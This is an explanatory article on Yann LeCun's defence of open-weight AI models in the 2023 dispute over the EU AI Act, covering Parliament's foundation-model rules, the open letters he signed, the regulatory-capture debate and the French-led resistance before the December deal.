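# Yann LeCun's defense of open-weight models in the 2023 dispute over the EU AI Act

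## The AI Act, open models and LeCun's position before the dispute

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021. The EU's institutions reached a political agreement on it in December 2023, after months of arguing over rules for companies that build large, general-purpose AI models and whether those rules should also bind developers who give their models away. Yann LeCun, a French-American computer scientist who was then chief AI scientist at Meta, the owner of Facebook, became one of the best-known opponents of regulating such models. Much of what he said in 2023 concerned the draft that the European Parliament adopted on 14 June.

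### How the EU makes a law

The Commission, the EU's executive, proposes a law of this kind. The directly elected Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, then amend the proposal. The Council's presidency passes to a different member state every six months, and the country holding it drafts the compromise texts.

Parliament and the Council each adopt a negotiating position, which the Council calls a "general approach". Their negotiators then meet the Commission behind closed doors, in talks called a trilogue, until they agree on a common text, and both bodies vote on it. The law firm Clifford Chance (2023) dates the Council's general approach on the AI Act to December 2022 and the start of the trilogue to just after Parliament's vote of 14 June 2023. So the executives who signed an open letter against Parliament's rules on 30 June were criticizing one side's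 opening position, with about five months of negotiation still to come.

### What counts as an open model

A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that others can adapt to many uses. The final Act's term for roughly the same thing is "general-purpose AI model." A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it turns an input into an output.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run, even if the developer withholds everything else. An open-source model must also have a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and share it. People disagree about how much a developer must publish to make a model possible to study. Source code is usually enough to explain what ordinary software does, but EleutherAI's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act* explains that a trained model's behaviour also depends on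 its training data and training process. The paper gives the example of Lensa, a photo app that produced sexualised pictures of women. A reporter could trace the problem to specific training images only because the underlying model's training data was public.

Meta offered the first of its open-weight Llama models, LLaMA, to approved researchers in February 2023, and released Llama 2 for research and commercial use that July. *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama* (Goldman, 2024) reports that Meta did not disclose the training data and restricted use by companies with more than 700 million monthly users. The Open Source Initiative, which coined the term "open source", later accused Meta of "polluting" the vocabulary. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, replied that only a handful of scientific and low-performing models would meet the Initiative's definition,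 and that nobody owns the term.

Mistral was the other company at the centre of the dispute. Arthur Mensch, from Google DeepMind, founded it in Paris in spring 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, two Meta researchers who had worked on LLaMA. On 13 June, the day before Parliament's vote, TechCrunch reported that the company had raised $113 million. Its first model, Mistral 7B, followed in September under the Apache 2.0 licence, a standard open-source licence with no cap on users. Mistral also kept its training data private, so on the strictest definition Mistral 7B is not open source either, though it comes much closer than Llama 2. LeCun and the press mostly used "open source" for all of these models.

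### From regulating uses to regulating models

The Commission's 2021 proposal classified AI by its use. It banned a few uses, put strict duties on "high-risk" ones such as hiring or credit scoring, and required some transparency in others. The Commission expected no more than 5 to 15 percent of applications to be high-risk, according to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, a legal analysis from the end of 2023. A company that only supplied a pre-trained model had to do little beyond cooperate with whoever built the regulated product.

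Slovenia, which held the Council presidency in the second half of 2021, proposed explicitly excluding general-purpose AI from the Act. France took over in January 2022 and proposed including it. Its compromise text of May 2022 (Council of the EU, 2022) added a new title on general-purpose AI systems and defined them to cover systems placed on the market "including as open source software". According to Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022), the text applied some of the high-risk duties to general-purpose systems that someone might use in a high-risk setting.

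In November 2023, however, France led the resistance to binding rules for foundation models. One shouldn't make too much of this reversal, because a presidency drafts on behalf of all the member states, and its text need not match what its own government wants. Also, neither ChatGPT nor Mistral existed in May 2022.

The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, under the Czech presidency. It kept the French approach and the open-source wording but left the details to a later implementing act, because the member states were increasingly divided on the question. It also let providers avoid the duties by excluding high-risk uses in their terms of use. OpenAI had released ChatGPT a few days earlier. Parliament was behind the Council, so it had time to react and wrote rules for the models themselves.

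### What Parliament adopted in June 2023

Parliament passed its text by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) contains a new Article 28b for anyone who provides a foundation model. Before putting the model on the market, the provider would have to:

- identify and reduce the harm it could foresee, whether to people's health, safety and basic rights, to the environment, or to democracy and the rule of law, for instance with the help of independent experts, and document the risks that remain;
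- use only datasets under suitable governance, with checks for bias;
- reach appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability, safety and cybersecurity, and test for them;
- limit energy use and waste, and make consumption measurable;
- write technical documentation and instructions for the companies that build on the model, and keep the documentation for ten years;
- run a quality management system;
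- register the model in an EU database.

Providers of generative models would also have to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, build in safeguards against illegal output, and publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data.

Article 28b applied to all models, including those "provided under free and open source licences". Article 2(5e) exempted AI components under free and open-source licences from the Act unless a provider marketed them as part of a high-risk system, a prohibited one, or one with transparency duties. But the article ends: "This exemption shall not apply to foundation models as defined in Art 3." The official summary, the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* page, lists the exemption but omits this exception.

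When the committees voted in May, Paul Keller already doubted, in Open Future's *Undermining the foundation of open source AI?* (2023), that the exemption covered anything except components that do nothing on their own. He also found a contradiction between Recital 12b, one of the explanatory passages at the front of the law, and Article 28b. Under the recital, putting open-source components on a public repository does not count as placing them on the market. The article applies to models that a provider places on the market, and expressly includes open-source ones. It was therefore unclear whether a volunteer group that uploaded a foundation model had to comply. The recital suggested that it did not, but recitals only help to interpret a law's articles and can't override them. Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, complained of the same mismatch in *Grassroots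 innovation in open models suggested amendments to the AI Act*.

A Stanford University study from the same month gives some evidence of how hard the duties would have been to meet. *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) graded ten leading providers against twelve of Parliament's requirements, for a maximum of 48 points. Bloom, an open model that more than a thousand researchers had built on a French public supercomputer, scored highest, with 36. GPT-4 got 25 and Meta's LLaMA 21 (Tech Brew, 2023). Open models did better on transparency and closed ones on risk mitigation, according to Axios' *Today's AI models flunk EU's draft rules, study finds* (2023).

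These numbers give the open-source side mixed support. Bloom, an open project without a large company behind it, came closest to complying, which makes it harder to argue that the rules were impossible for such projects. Bloom did, however, have public computing time and institutional support that most volunteers lack. LLaMA, whose weights were by then widely available online, scored below a closed model, so public weights were evidently not the kind of disclosure Parliament was asking for.

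### What open-source developers wanted instead

LAION, a German non-profit that publishes large training datasets, wrote *An Open Letter to the European Parliament* around the end of April 2023. LAION asked that open-source research and development reasonably be able to comply with the Act, with exemptions where a rule was meant for closed models sold as a service; that duties be proportional to risk; and that the EU build public supercomputing facilities for AI research. The supporters included Jürgen Schmidhuber, Sepp Hochreiter, Bernhard Schölkopf and Robin Rombach, a co-developer of Stable Diffusion, but not LeCun. The letter described open-source AI as including open training data and training code, which would exclude Llama.

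In Open Future's *Concerns Over the Impact of the AI Act on Open-Source R&D* (2023), Zuzanna Warso agreed that the law should protect open development. But she argued that foundation models carry some risks that can't be fully addressed at the application level, so developers have to tackle them during research and development. If she is right, a law that regulates only uses will leave some risks partly unaddressed, however well it is drafted. Whether regulating uses is enough is probably the most important disagreement in the dispute, and people in the open-source camp disagree about it with each other as well as with their critics.

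After the trilogue began, LAION and Open Future joined EleutherAI, GitHub, Hugging Face and Creative Commons in the coalition paper that uses the Lensa example. The coalition asked for a clear definition of "AI component"; confirmation that developing components together and posting them publicly triggers no duties; support for a new EU AI Office that would work with open-source developers; a research exemption that allows limited real-world testing; and proportionate rules for foundation models.

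The last of these is the most detailed. EleutherAI and its partners went through Article 28b and identified the requirements that a volunteer project could not meet. A quality management system needs an intended final product and staff who know the law. Outside auditors cost money. Only the owner of the computing cluster can measure its energy use accurately. A group with no legal existence cannot promise to keep documents for ten years, and EleutherAI itself had been such a group for nearly three years.

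But the coalition accepted that every foundation model on the market should meet the duties on risk assessment, data governance, technical documentation and generative AI. It wanted the remaining duties to apply only to models in commercial deployment or above a threshold that the AI Office would set. Its members, which published open models themselves, were asking for less than LeCun, who objected to regulating the technology at all.

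### LeCun before the dispute

LeCun made his name with convolutional neural networks, a design that made it practical for computers to recognise handwriting and, later, objects in photographs. He shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on deep learning. He was a longtime professor at New York University when Mark Zuckerberg hired him in 2013 to run Facebook's new AI laboratory, FAIR. He told Goldman that his first question was whether the company would open-source its work.

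LeCun had practical as well as principled reasons for favoring openness. Scientists want recognition from other scientists, he told The Next Web (2020), and the best of them won't join a laboratory that forbids them to talk about their research. He also didn't worry about rivals copying the research, since the value of the technology came largely from Facebook's ability to deploy it in its own services. His belief in openness predated the dispute over the AI Act, and openness cost his employer much less than it would have cost a company that makes its money by selling access to its models.

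In June 2021, two months after the Commission's proposal, LeCun told the news agency AFP, "I am generally in favour of regulating a particular application rather than a ..." (Barthelemy, 2021, *Facebook AI guru says regulate its use, not the tech*). He thought the proposal was well meant but feared that overly restrictive rules would slow researchers down and leave Europe behind. On facial recognition, he wanted to keep useful applications, such as proving one's identity to a bank, but asked for "very strict regulations" to stop anyone identifying people as they pass through public places.

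The proposal he was criticising already did roughly what he recommended, since it regulated applications. His complaint at that point can only have been about how strict it was. Over the next two years his position did not change, but the draft moved away from his principle, first in the Council and then much further in Parliament. He did not mention open source in the published interview, and it became prominent in his argument only once Meta had a significant model to defend.

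In November 2022 Meta's FAIR lab released Galactica, a language model for scientific text, and withdrew it after three days because it invented papers and produced offensive nonsense. According to GZERO Media, LeCun had proposed making its successor, LLaMA, open, but Meta limited it to researchers who applied. When someone on X asked him why, he answered that after the last open release people "threw vitriol at our face". LLaMA's weights leaked within weeks anyway, and Meta's takedown requests did not stop them from spreading. In June 2023 two US senators wrote to Zuckerberg to warn of fraud, malware and harassment.

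LeCun drew the opposite lesson from the leak. Developers were asking Meta for a version they could legally build on, and he has said people told him it could create an entire industry. Meta's leaders debated the next release in weekly calls. Opponents asked how the company would charge for something it had given away, and what its legal position would be if someone used the model for hacking. LeCun argued for release. Goldman names Joelle Pineau, the head of FAIR, as his ally. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports that LeCun named Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, at a Paris technology fair in 2026. The accounts are compatible, and in both Zuckerberg made the decision.

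Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, five weeks after Parliament's vote. Under Parliament's text, Meta could hardly have claimed that it was only sharing research on a public repository, because it was offering a commercial licence and Fortune (2023) reported that Microsoft's cloud service would power the model. Article 28b would have applied in full to Llama 2, whose release LeCun had just spent months arguing for.

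## June to November 2023: the letters LeCun signed and the case he made

### The June letter

LeCun joined a public protest against Parliament's text on 30 June 2023, about two and a half weeks before Meta released Llama 2. More than 150 people, most of them company executives, signed an open letter to the EU's institutions, *Artificial Intelligence: Europe's chance to rejoin the technological avant-garde*. Mukherjee (2023) reported for Reuters that the organisers were Cédric O, a former French digital minister; René Obermann, the chairman of Airbus; and Jeannette zu Fürstenberg, founding partner of the venture capital firm La Famiglia. LeCun signed as Meta's chief AI scientist and as a professor at New York University. Mistral's three founders also signed.

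The signatories' case was economic. They wrote that Parliament wanted to regulate foundation models heavily "regardless of their use cases", which would expose the companies that develop and use them to disproportionate compliance costs and liability risks. Innovative companies might then move abroad and investors might pull their money out of European AI, leaving Europe less productive than the United States. They also thought culture was at stake, since language models would replace search engines and become people's everyday assistants. But they put no figure on the costs and didn't name any duty in Article 28b that they wanted removed. EleutherAI's coalition paper gives much more detail on which duties a small developer could not meet.

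The signatories wanted the law to state broad principles instead of detailed rules, with an EU body of experts putting those principles into practice and adapting them in dialogue with business. They did not ask for an open-source exemption or mention open source. They also accepted more regulation than LeCun's later statements would suggest. They wrote that a duty of care in developing models, standard labels on AI-generated content and safety testing before the introduction of new models "must be enforced". Such testing regulates the model itself, regardless of how it is later used. In the next paragraph, however, they called it bureaucratic to anchor the regulation of generative AI in law. The two passages are consistent only if the expert body would have had the power to impose testing, which the signatories did not specify.

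Dragoș Tudorache, the Romanian MEP who co-led Parliament's work on the Act, told Reuters that the signatories had "not carefully read the text" and were reacting to "a few who have a vested interest in this topic". He said the draft already included their suggestions. Other MEPs and the Commission also reacted angrily, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023). Tudorache was partly right, since Parliament's text already required testing and some transparency about AI-generated content. He had less of an answer to O's complaint to Mukherjee that Parliament had moved from "a risk-based approach to a technology-based approach", because Parliament had deliberately made that change.

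Tudorache didn't name the few. O signed the June letter as a former secretary of state, and by the autumn he had signed another statement with Mistral as his affiliation. Most of the companies on the list, such as Carrefour, Heineken and Renault, were more likely to use foundation models than to build them. Shin (2023), in *Over 150 top execs fear Europe will create a 'critical productivity gap'*, quotes Francine Bennett, interim director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI ethics. Bennett argued that without the Act's rules the full burden of compliance would fall on developers and deployers, and that this was more likely to stifle innovation. If she was right, some of the signatories were lobbying for a change that would have increased their own compliance burden.

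### The Mozilla statement and the letter to Biden

LeCun attended the AI Safety Summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, and signed two more letters around that time. Both dealt with open models, though neither was about the AI Act.

Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* drew 1,821 signatures. LeCun, Mensch and O signed it, as did Jean-Noël Barrot, then France's digital minister. People who were not allies of Meta also signed, such as Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League and Amba Kak of AI Now, as well as Stella Biderman of EleutherAI and Paul Keller of Open Future.

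The signatories granted that "openly available models come with risks and vulnerabilities", because malicious people can abuse them and ill-equipped developers can deploy them. But they said the same is true of proprietary technology, and that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. They called the idea that only tight proprietary control could protect society "naive at best, dangerous at worst". They also warned that rushing towards the wrong kind of regulation could concentrate power, but did not say which kind was wrong. The signatories acknowledged that they had different views on how developers should manage and release open models, and one of their stated aims was to help regulators monitor large AI systems. The Mozilla statement is therefore good evidence that a wide range of people valued openness, but not that they shared LeCun's view of the AI Act.

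The other letter was a protest from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz to President Biden about the executive order on AI he had signed on 30 October, which included reporting requirements for companies. Mensch signed the letter, as the Portland Press Herald reported, and so did the head of the e-commerce company Shopify. LeCun and the programmer John Carmack also signed, according to *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, an If Anyone Builds It page by critics who want much stricter control of AI.

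The signatories of this letter told Biden that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved" the "black box" problem, which is that nobody can follow the reasoning inside an AI model. This was false, and LeCun was better placed than almost any other signatory to catch the mistake. Neel Nanda, who runs a team at Google DeepMind that studies the inner workings of models, said that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known the claim was false. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, later conceded the point, and Carmack said he hadn't proofread what he signed.

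An important argument for open models depends on this mistake. In a statement to the US Senate that repeats the black-box claim, Casado described thousands or even millions of eyes searching each line of open-source code for flaws. People can check ordinary code line by line, but they can't check a model's weights that way, because the weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read. Outsiders who download them can still learn a good deal by experimenting on the model.

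### Products and research

LeCun made his own case in interviews and on X, much of it in the two weeks before the summit. "Regulating research and development in AI is incredibly counterproductive," he told the Financial Times in an interview published on 19 October. In a 1 November post that DailyAI reproduces, he wrote that "Regulating product deployment is fine" and called it necessary for life-critical applications such as driving assistance. He and his allies opposed regulating research and development, "particularly with arbitrary limits on computation levels". He was presumably criticizing Biden's order, which singled out models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

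LeCun had stated the same principle in 2021, and others in the dispute adopted it. In *Keep Open Source Free* (2023), Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google's AI lab, drew the same line between technology and applications and also credited LeCun with it. When Mistral set out its position on the AI Act in November, LeCun summed it up on X as "regulate products, don't regulate technology", according to an archive of his posts hosted on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

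The principle is reasonable, but it does not show that Parliament's text was wrong, because Article 28b did not apply to research until a provider put a model on the market. The question is whether releasing a model's weights counts as research or as deployment. The commercial release of Llama 2 looks a lot like the product deployment that LeCun said it was fine to regulate.

LeCun could answer that model weights harm nobody until someone builds something with them, and that the law should deal with whoever does. That works well for a bank that uses a model to score loans, because the regulator can find the bank, but badly for anonymous users. It also does nothing about the risks that, as Warso argued, can't be fully addressed at the application level.

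### Who would gain from the rules

Regulatory capture happens when firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. LeCun told the Financial Times that the companies demanding AI rules "want regulatory capture under the guise of AI safety", and that they had a "superiority complex" about being the only ones fit to develop AI. Max Tegmark, a physicist who had called for a pause in AI development, challenged him on X to make arguments. LeCun replied on 29 October that "Altman, Hassabis, and Amodei are the ones doing massive corporate lobbying at the moment", referring to the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. He added that if regulation killed off open-source AI, a few companies from the American West Coast and China would control "people's entire digital diet".

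In another post he colour-coded AI companies, apparently by how open they were. He wrote that "IBM, HuggingFace, and Mistral are in the green category" and that Google was "turning red" (the text is on Hugging Face).

The argument has some merit, because complying with a law has fixed costs that a large company can bear more easily. Georg Ringe, a law professor at the University of Hamburg, told Shin that "the Googles of this world" have "an armada of lawyers" and that start-ups would have the problem. Microsoft's vice chair, Brad Smith, had told Congress that he supported licensing AI through an independent government body. A committee of the House of Lords warned of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture, according to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024).

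Hassabis responded two days after LeCun's post. "I pretty much disagree with most of those comments from Yann," he told CNBC in an interview that NBC Chicago carried as *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over 'fearmongering' claim*. He denied seeking regulatory capture and said he worried about present harms such as misinformation and bias, misuse by bad actors, and, in the longer term, the difficulty of controlling very capable systems. He wanted to begin work on rules well before "the eve of some of these dangerous things happening".

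A denial from the accused doesn't count for much, but Geoffrey Hinton's reply is harder to dismiss because, as he pointed out on X, he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the existential threat. LeCun thought Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were "inadvertently helping" the people who wanted to lock up AI research. That may be true, but it doesn't affect whether Hinton and Bengio are right about the danger.

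The accusation also fits Brussels poorly. In May 2023 Altman threatened to withdraw ChatGPT from Europe if the coming laws proved too hard to comply with, though he later backed down. A company that wanted Article 28b as a barrier against competitors would have had no reason to threaten to leave because of it. Vranken argues in *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* that the largest technology companies have too often succeeded in preventing EU regulation that would have restrained them. Capture is a more plausible worry about the licensing schemes under discussion in Washington. Even there, as Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* argues, a safety rule isn't capture merely because large companies can live with it. At the end of the summit, Meta itself signed a non-binding agreement to let governments test its models before release.

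If motives count, Meta's count against it too. The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future controlled by a few* suggests that Meta may have wanted its models to become a kind of operating system for AI applications, like Android on phones, and to earn money from services around them. Meta's licence also shows that it was not a disinterested supporter of competition. The Open Source Initiative (2025) later complained to the Commission that Meta barred developers from using Llama to train other AI systems, and said such models are open only "until a business wants to compete" with their makers.

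Still, The Decoder points out that LeCun could have worked almost anywhere, and he was arguing for openness long before Llama existed. Meta's interest is a good reason to check his claims, but it doesn't make them false. The same goes for the interests he attributed to Altman, Hassabis and Amodei.

The worry about regulatory capture continued after the dispute. In July 2026 Hassabis proposed an industry-funded American standards body to test frontier models before release, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes that start-ups and open-source developers would find certification much harder than OpenAI, Google or Anthropic would. But Google and OpenAI joined a letter supporting open weights that month, which one would not have expected from LeCun's account of their motives.

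### Openness, safety and culture

LeCun's positive case for open models began with a prediction he gave the Financial Times, that "everyone's interaction with the digital world will be mediated by AI systems." If so, whoever controls those systems has a great deal of influence over what people read and believe. He wrote on X that AI would become the repository of all human knowledge and culture, so the platforms had to be "open source and freely available" and anyone should be able to add to them (quoted in Tangermann, *Godfather of AI Warns That Powerful Companies Are Seizing Control of It*). He imagined the community contributing to them as it does to Wikipedia.

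Open weights do help here, because a university or a small company can train a model like Mistral 7B further on a language its makers neglected, without asking anyone's permission.

But the comparison with Wikipedia makes Llama seem more collaborative than it is. Wikipedia's editors change the encyclopedia that everyone reads, while someone who adapts Llama gets a separate model, and Meta decides what goes into the next version. LeCun's argument about culture supports open source in the strict sense, with public data and a way to contribute, which is much more than Meta was offering.

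He also compared AI with the internet, which in his view had flourished only because it stayed open and decentralised despite early calls for control. The Mozilla statement went further, claiming that openness makes AI safer. Hinton responded sarcastically to this kind of argument: "Let's open source nuclear weapons too to make them safer." Julian Togelius, an AI researcher at New York University, objected to the nuclear comparison, arguing that AI covers many techniques with many uses and needs no costly, centralised production.

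Togelius is right about those differences, but the way flaws get fixed is enough to show the problem. When someone finds a flaw in open-source software, the maintainers publish a fix and users install it because they want the program to be secure. Someone who means to misuse a model can ignore the fix and keep the old copy. A company that runs a closed model can change it for everyone overnight or cut off a user, but nobody can recall released weights, as Meta had discovered when LLaMA leaked. In its own July 2026 letter for open weights, the industry concedes this danger "up front", in the words of The State of AI.

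Outside researchers find problems in open models that a company might miss or hide, but nobody can take back a dangerous open model once it is released. Which of these matters more depends on how much harm a given model can do.

### Misuse and the weakness of current systems

LeCun thought the models of 2023 could do very little harm. He told the Financial Times that they "do not understand how the world works" and could neither plan nor really reason. He compared regulating them to regulating jet airliners in 1925, before anyone had invented such planes, and said the debate about existential risk was "very premature" until someone could design a system that learned as well as a cat. He called the idea that AI might wipe out humanity "preposterous".

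That is a reply to people who fear extinction, but most of Article 28b was about more ordinary harms. A model can produce fake intimate images of a real person without being able to plan or to learn like a cat.

The critics the Financial Times referred to were worried about misuse, particularly disinformation, cyber warfare and bioterrorism. WIRED asked LeCun about misuse in an interview published in December. He answered that bad actors would need 2,000 GPUs, the chips used for AI, somewhere nobody could detect them, along with a lot of money and talent.

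This argument applies to training a large model from scratch, not to misusing an existing one. To misuse Llama 2, someone only has to download it, because Meta has already paid for the training. Removing a model's safeguards may take some fine-tuning, which means further training on a relatively small set of examples, but that costs far less than training from scratch. The NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, noted in a request for public comment that the computing power needed to fine-tune open models was "continually shrinking", and that this created opportunities for malicious actors. It gave non-consensual intimate images and mass disinformation as examples of harms that a lack of monitoring might worsen. Hassabis had similarly told CNBC that misuse was a question of the "proliferation" of these systems and of access to them.

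LeCun's remark about 2,000 GPUs is also in tension with another claim he made that autumn. Togelius had argued that regulating AI at the technical level would require broad surveillance of people's computers. LeCun agreed that it would mean "unacceptable levels of policing" and restrict the "freedom to compute", as Benzinga's *Meta Chief AI Scientist Slams Overbearing AI Regulations* reports. But if training a dangerous model takes a cluster of chips too big to hide, a government can regulate such training without monitoring personal computers. It would have to monitor them only to control what people do with weights they have already downloaded, which is a reason to impose any checks before the release.

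LeCun's argument is stronger for the worst kinds of misuse. If a would-be bioterrorist can learn little from a model that they couldn't learn in a library, publishing its weights adds little danger, however much the model cost to train.

The argument that models are too weak to be dangerous, however, holds only until they improve, but released weights remain usable indefinitely. The Next Web's *European companies hate the EU's new AI rules* (2023) pointed out in June that nobody expected the Act to come into force before 2026, so legislators were writing rules for models that did not yet exist. LeCun himself said there was "no question" that machines smarter than people would come.

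His jet analogy does raise a real difficulty, since an official in 1925 could not have written sensible safety rules for a jet. The June letter contained a better answer than LeCun gave in his interviews. An expert body with power to revise the rules could have started with light duties and tightened them as evidence came in, whereas LeCun wanted to leave the models alone.

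## November and December 2023: the French-led resistance and the deal

### The walkout of 10 November

Spain held the Council presidency in the second half of 2023, so it had to find a text that both Parliament and the member states could accept. It proposed regulating foundation models in two tiers. Basic transparency and documentation requirements would apply to every model, and heavier ones only to models in use at scale. The organised open-source developers were close to getting what they had asked for. Paul Keller and Zuzanna Warso recognised key parts of the proposal from the coalition paper they had helped write in July, as they explain in Open Future's *The EU should not trust AI companies to self-regulate* (2023).

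IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations* reports that France, Germany and other large member states asked Spain to withdraw the approach at a technical meeting on 10 November. That left Spain without a clear mandate, and Parliament's representatives walked out together, according to Table.Media. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, said he would have given the law "maybe 0% or 10% chance" that Friday, according to IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*. Ng thought France and Germany had objected "with good reason".

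LeCun commented on X, "Interesting development." When a critic called the resistance a last-second attempt by big tech to exempt language models, LeCun replied, "This is open source AI versus closed and proprietary AI." He put Mistral, Aleph Alpha, Hugging Face, Meta and IBM on the open side, according to the archive on Hugging Face.

Aleph Alpha, a German start-up, doesn't belong on that list because it sold access to its main models, called Luminous, and kept their weights private. It was also the company the German government most wanted to protect, so openness can't explain the whole alliance. Meyer (2023), in *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*, points to a simpler motive: Germany was championing Aleph Alpha, and France had Mistral.

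### Mensch's comparison with a programming language

Mensch set out Mistral's position in a post on 16 November, which Willison (2023) quotes. "We cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage," Mensch wrote. He argued that governments don't regulate the programming language C just because people can write malware in it. They ban the malware instead, and engineers strengthen networks. Mensch saw foundation models as a more abstract way of programming a computer than C, and concluded that "nothing in their behaviour justifies a change in the regulatory framework".

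LeCun endorsed the post and added that if governments did regulate open-source foundation models, they should at least not do it "in ways that favor incumbents". This was a weaker demand than asking them to leave the technology alone, and a tiered law could have met it.

Unlike C, a model can supply some of the skill needed to write malware, an important difference that the comparison leaves out. Sifted reported that Mistral 7B would give detailed instructions for making a bomb, and that Llama, ChatGPT and Bard would not. "It was not a mistake," Mensch said. He thought that the maker of an application was responsible for distributing it safely, and that Mistral should provide tools for adding safeguards. But someone who downloads the model to learn how to make a bomb has no reason to add them.

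LeCun had a better defence than Mensch's, at least for the models of 2023. Someone on X asked whether a language model had ever given anybody a harmful capability that wasn't already described on the open web. LeCun called this "pretty much the most important question" about short-term risks and said there was no clear evidence so far that one had. His claim concerns how capable the models were and doesn't bear on Mensch's comparison of them to the programming language C.

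Mensch's other comparison, to engines, weakens his argument, because regulators do check engines separately from the machines that use them. The EU's aviation safety agency, for example, certifies aircraft engines in their own right. It makes sense to regulate a component directly if many products depend on it and its maker understands it best, and supporters of binding rules said both were true of foundation models. *Protect the EU AI Act* (2023), from the Future of Life Institute, whose president is Max Tegmark, adds that companies such as OpenAI charge for access to what they build, which makes it hard to say that only the final application is a product.

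### The three-country paper

On 17 November President Macron warned against "punitive" rules at the launch of Kyutai, a non-profit AI laboratory in Paris dedicated to open science. LeCun sat on its scientific board. Two of its researchers, Hervé Jégou and Alexandre Défossez, had come from FAIR, LeCun's own laboratory. He called their departure a loss for FAIR, though he was happy for them.

The next day, a Saturday, the French, German and Italian governments circulated their joint document, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. They wrote that the risks lie in applying AI systems "rather than in the technology itself". They opposed "un-tested norms" for foundation models and asked for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct".

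The mandatory part was a model card, a document in which the developer of each foundation model would publicly describe what the model could do and where it failed. The governments suggested including the number of parameters, the intended uses, the results of studies on bias, and red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. An AI governance body could write guidelines and check the cards. There would be no sanctions at first. The EU could introduce them after an observation period and an impact assessment if developers repeatedly broke the transparency rules and didn't correct the problem.

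Keller and Warso called "mandatory self-regulation" an oxymoron. That is a little unfair, since the cards themselves were compulsory and partly overlapped with the basic tier in Spain's proposal. Voss noticed the overlap too, writing that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information duties, "which is exactly what we ask for in the AI Act". So the two sides were closer on what developers should disclose than on what should happen to a company that refused, or on whether the most capable models should have extra duties.

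LeCun told WIRED in December that the three governments had demanded a special provision for open source, but they didn't do so in this paper. The words "open source" appear nowhere in it, and "openness" appears once, in reference to competition on digital markets. The governments wanted a card for every foundation model, with no exception for those that developers give away. They also said they were "opposed to a two-tier approach", although EleutherAI and its partners had suggested two tiers to protect small open projects.

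The governments may still have asked privately for an open-source provision during the next three weeks, and the final talks did produce an exemption. But Parliament had already written one for open-source components in June, so we can't infer from the final exemption who asked for it. The paper does include LeCun's principle of regulating applications instead of technology. Mistral and Aleph Alpha also held that principle, and the Commission had built its 2021 proposal on it.

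Parliament's negotiators answered about a week later with a discussion paper calling for basic technical transparency from all general-purpose models and further binding duties, such as testing and cybersecurity, for those that posed systemic risks. Open Future reported that they also offered to exempt basic research, development and prototyping before commercial release. This offer appears to have given LeCun most of what he had asked for that autumn, unless he considered the commercial release of a finished model to be research.

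### LeCun and the French government

LeCun said in the WIRED interview that he had talked with the French government, not with EU officials, and that the government had accepted his message early on.

He also had a formal connection to the government. On 19 September Prime Minister Élisabeth Borne had installed a committee on generative AI. Hôtel de Matignon's *La Première ministre, Élisabeth Borne, a installé le premier comité* (2023) lists LeCun, Mensch and Cédric O as members. Borne's office described O as a consultant and former secretary of state and didn't mention Mistral. Other members included a trade unionist, a law professor and a scientific director from Google. The committee had six months to propose changes to France's national AI strategy. Borne's office listed regulation suited to different sectors among the country's needs, which fits LeCun's views, but it did not ask the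 committee to set France's position in the trilogue.

In the days before the deal, Macron made LeCun a knight of the Légion d'honneur at the Élysée Palace. LeCun clearly had access, but it is much harder to tell whether he changed anyone's mind. The main evidence is his own account, and a government that accepts a message early may already have agreed with it. France also had a promising start-up to protect, which was making the same argument.

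Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that monitors lobbying in Brussels, attributes the outcome to Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Mistral had 22 employees, and its representatives had met Roberto Viola, the head of the Commission's digital department, within little more than two months of its founding. Representatives of Mistral and another French start-up, Dust, also had dinner with Macron. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, later wrote that Macron had made an announcement based on something Polu had said the week before.

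Corporate Europe Observatory describes Cédric O as Mistral's main lobbyist. In 2022, as secretary of state, he said, "As far as I'm concerned, we need more regulation." When he left office, France's transparency authority barred him from lobbying his former colleagues in government. His Mistral shares have reportedly earned him 23 million euros. In Germany, Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023. In its lobbying papers, the company insisted that the law should regulate only the applications of AI models, and the German government adopted this position.

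The group campaigns against corporate influence, so its claim that the two companies "captured" the process deserves some caution. The meetings show that the companies had access, and Polu's boast is only one man's impression of why Macron acted. But the group's account gives Mistral and O a much larger role than it gives LeCun. The article doesn't name him, though it lists Meta among the members of Borne's committee, which must be a reference to him.

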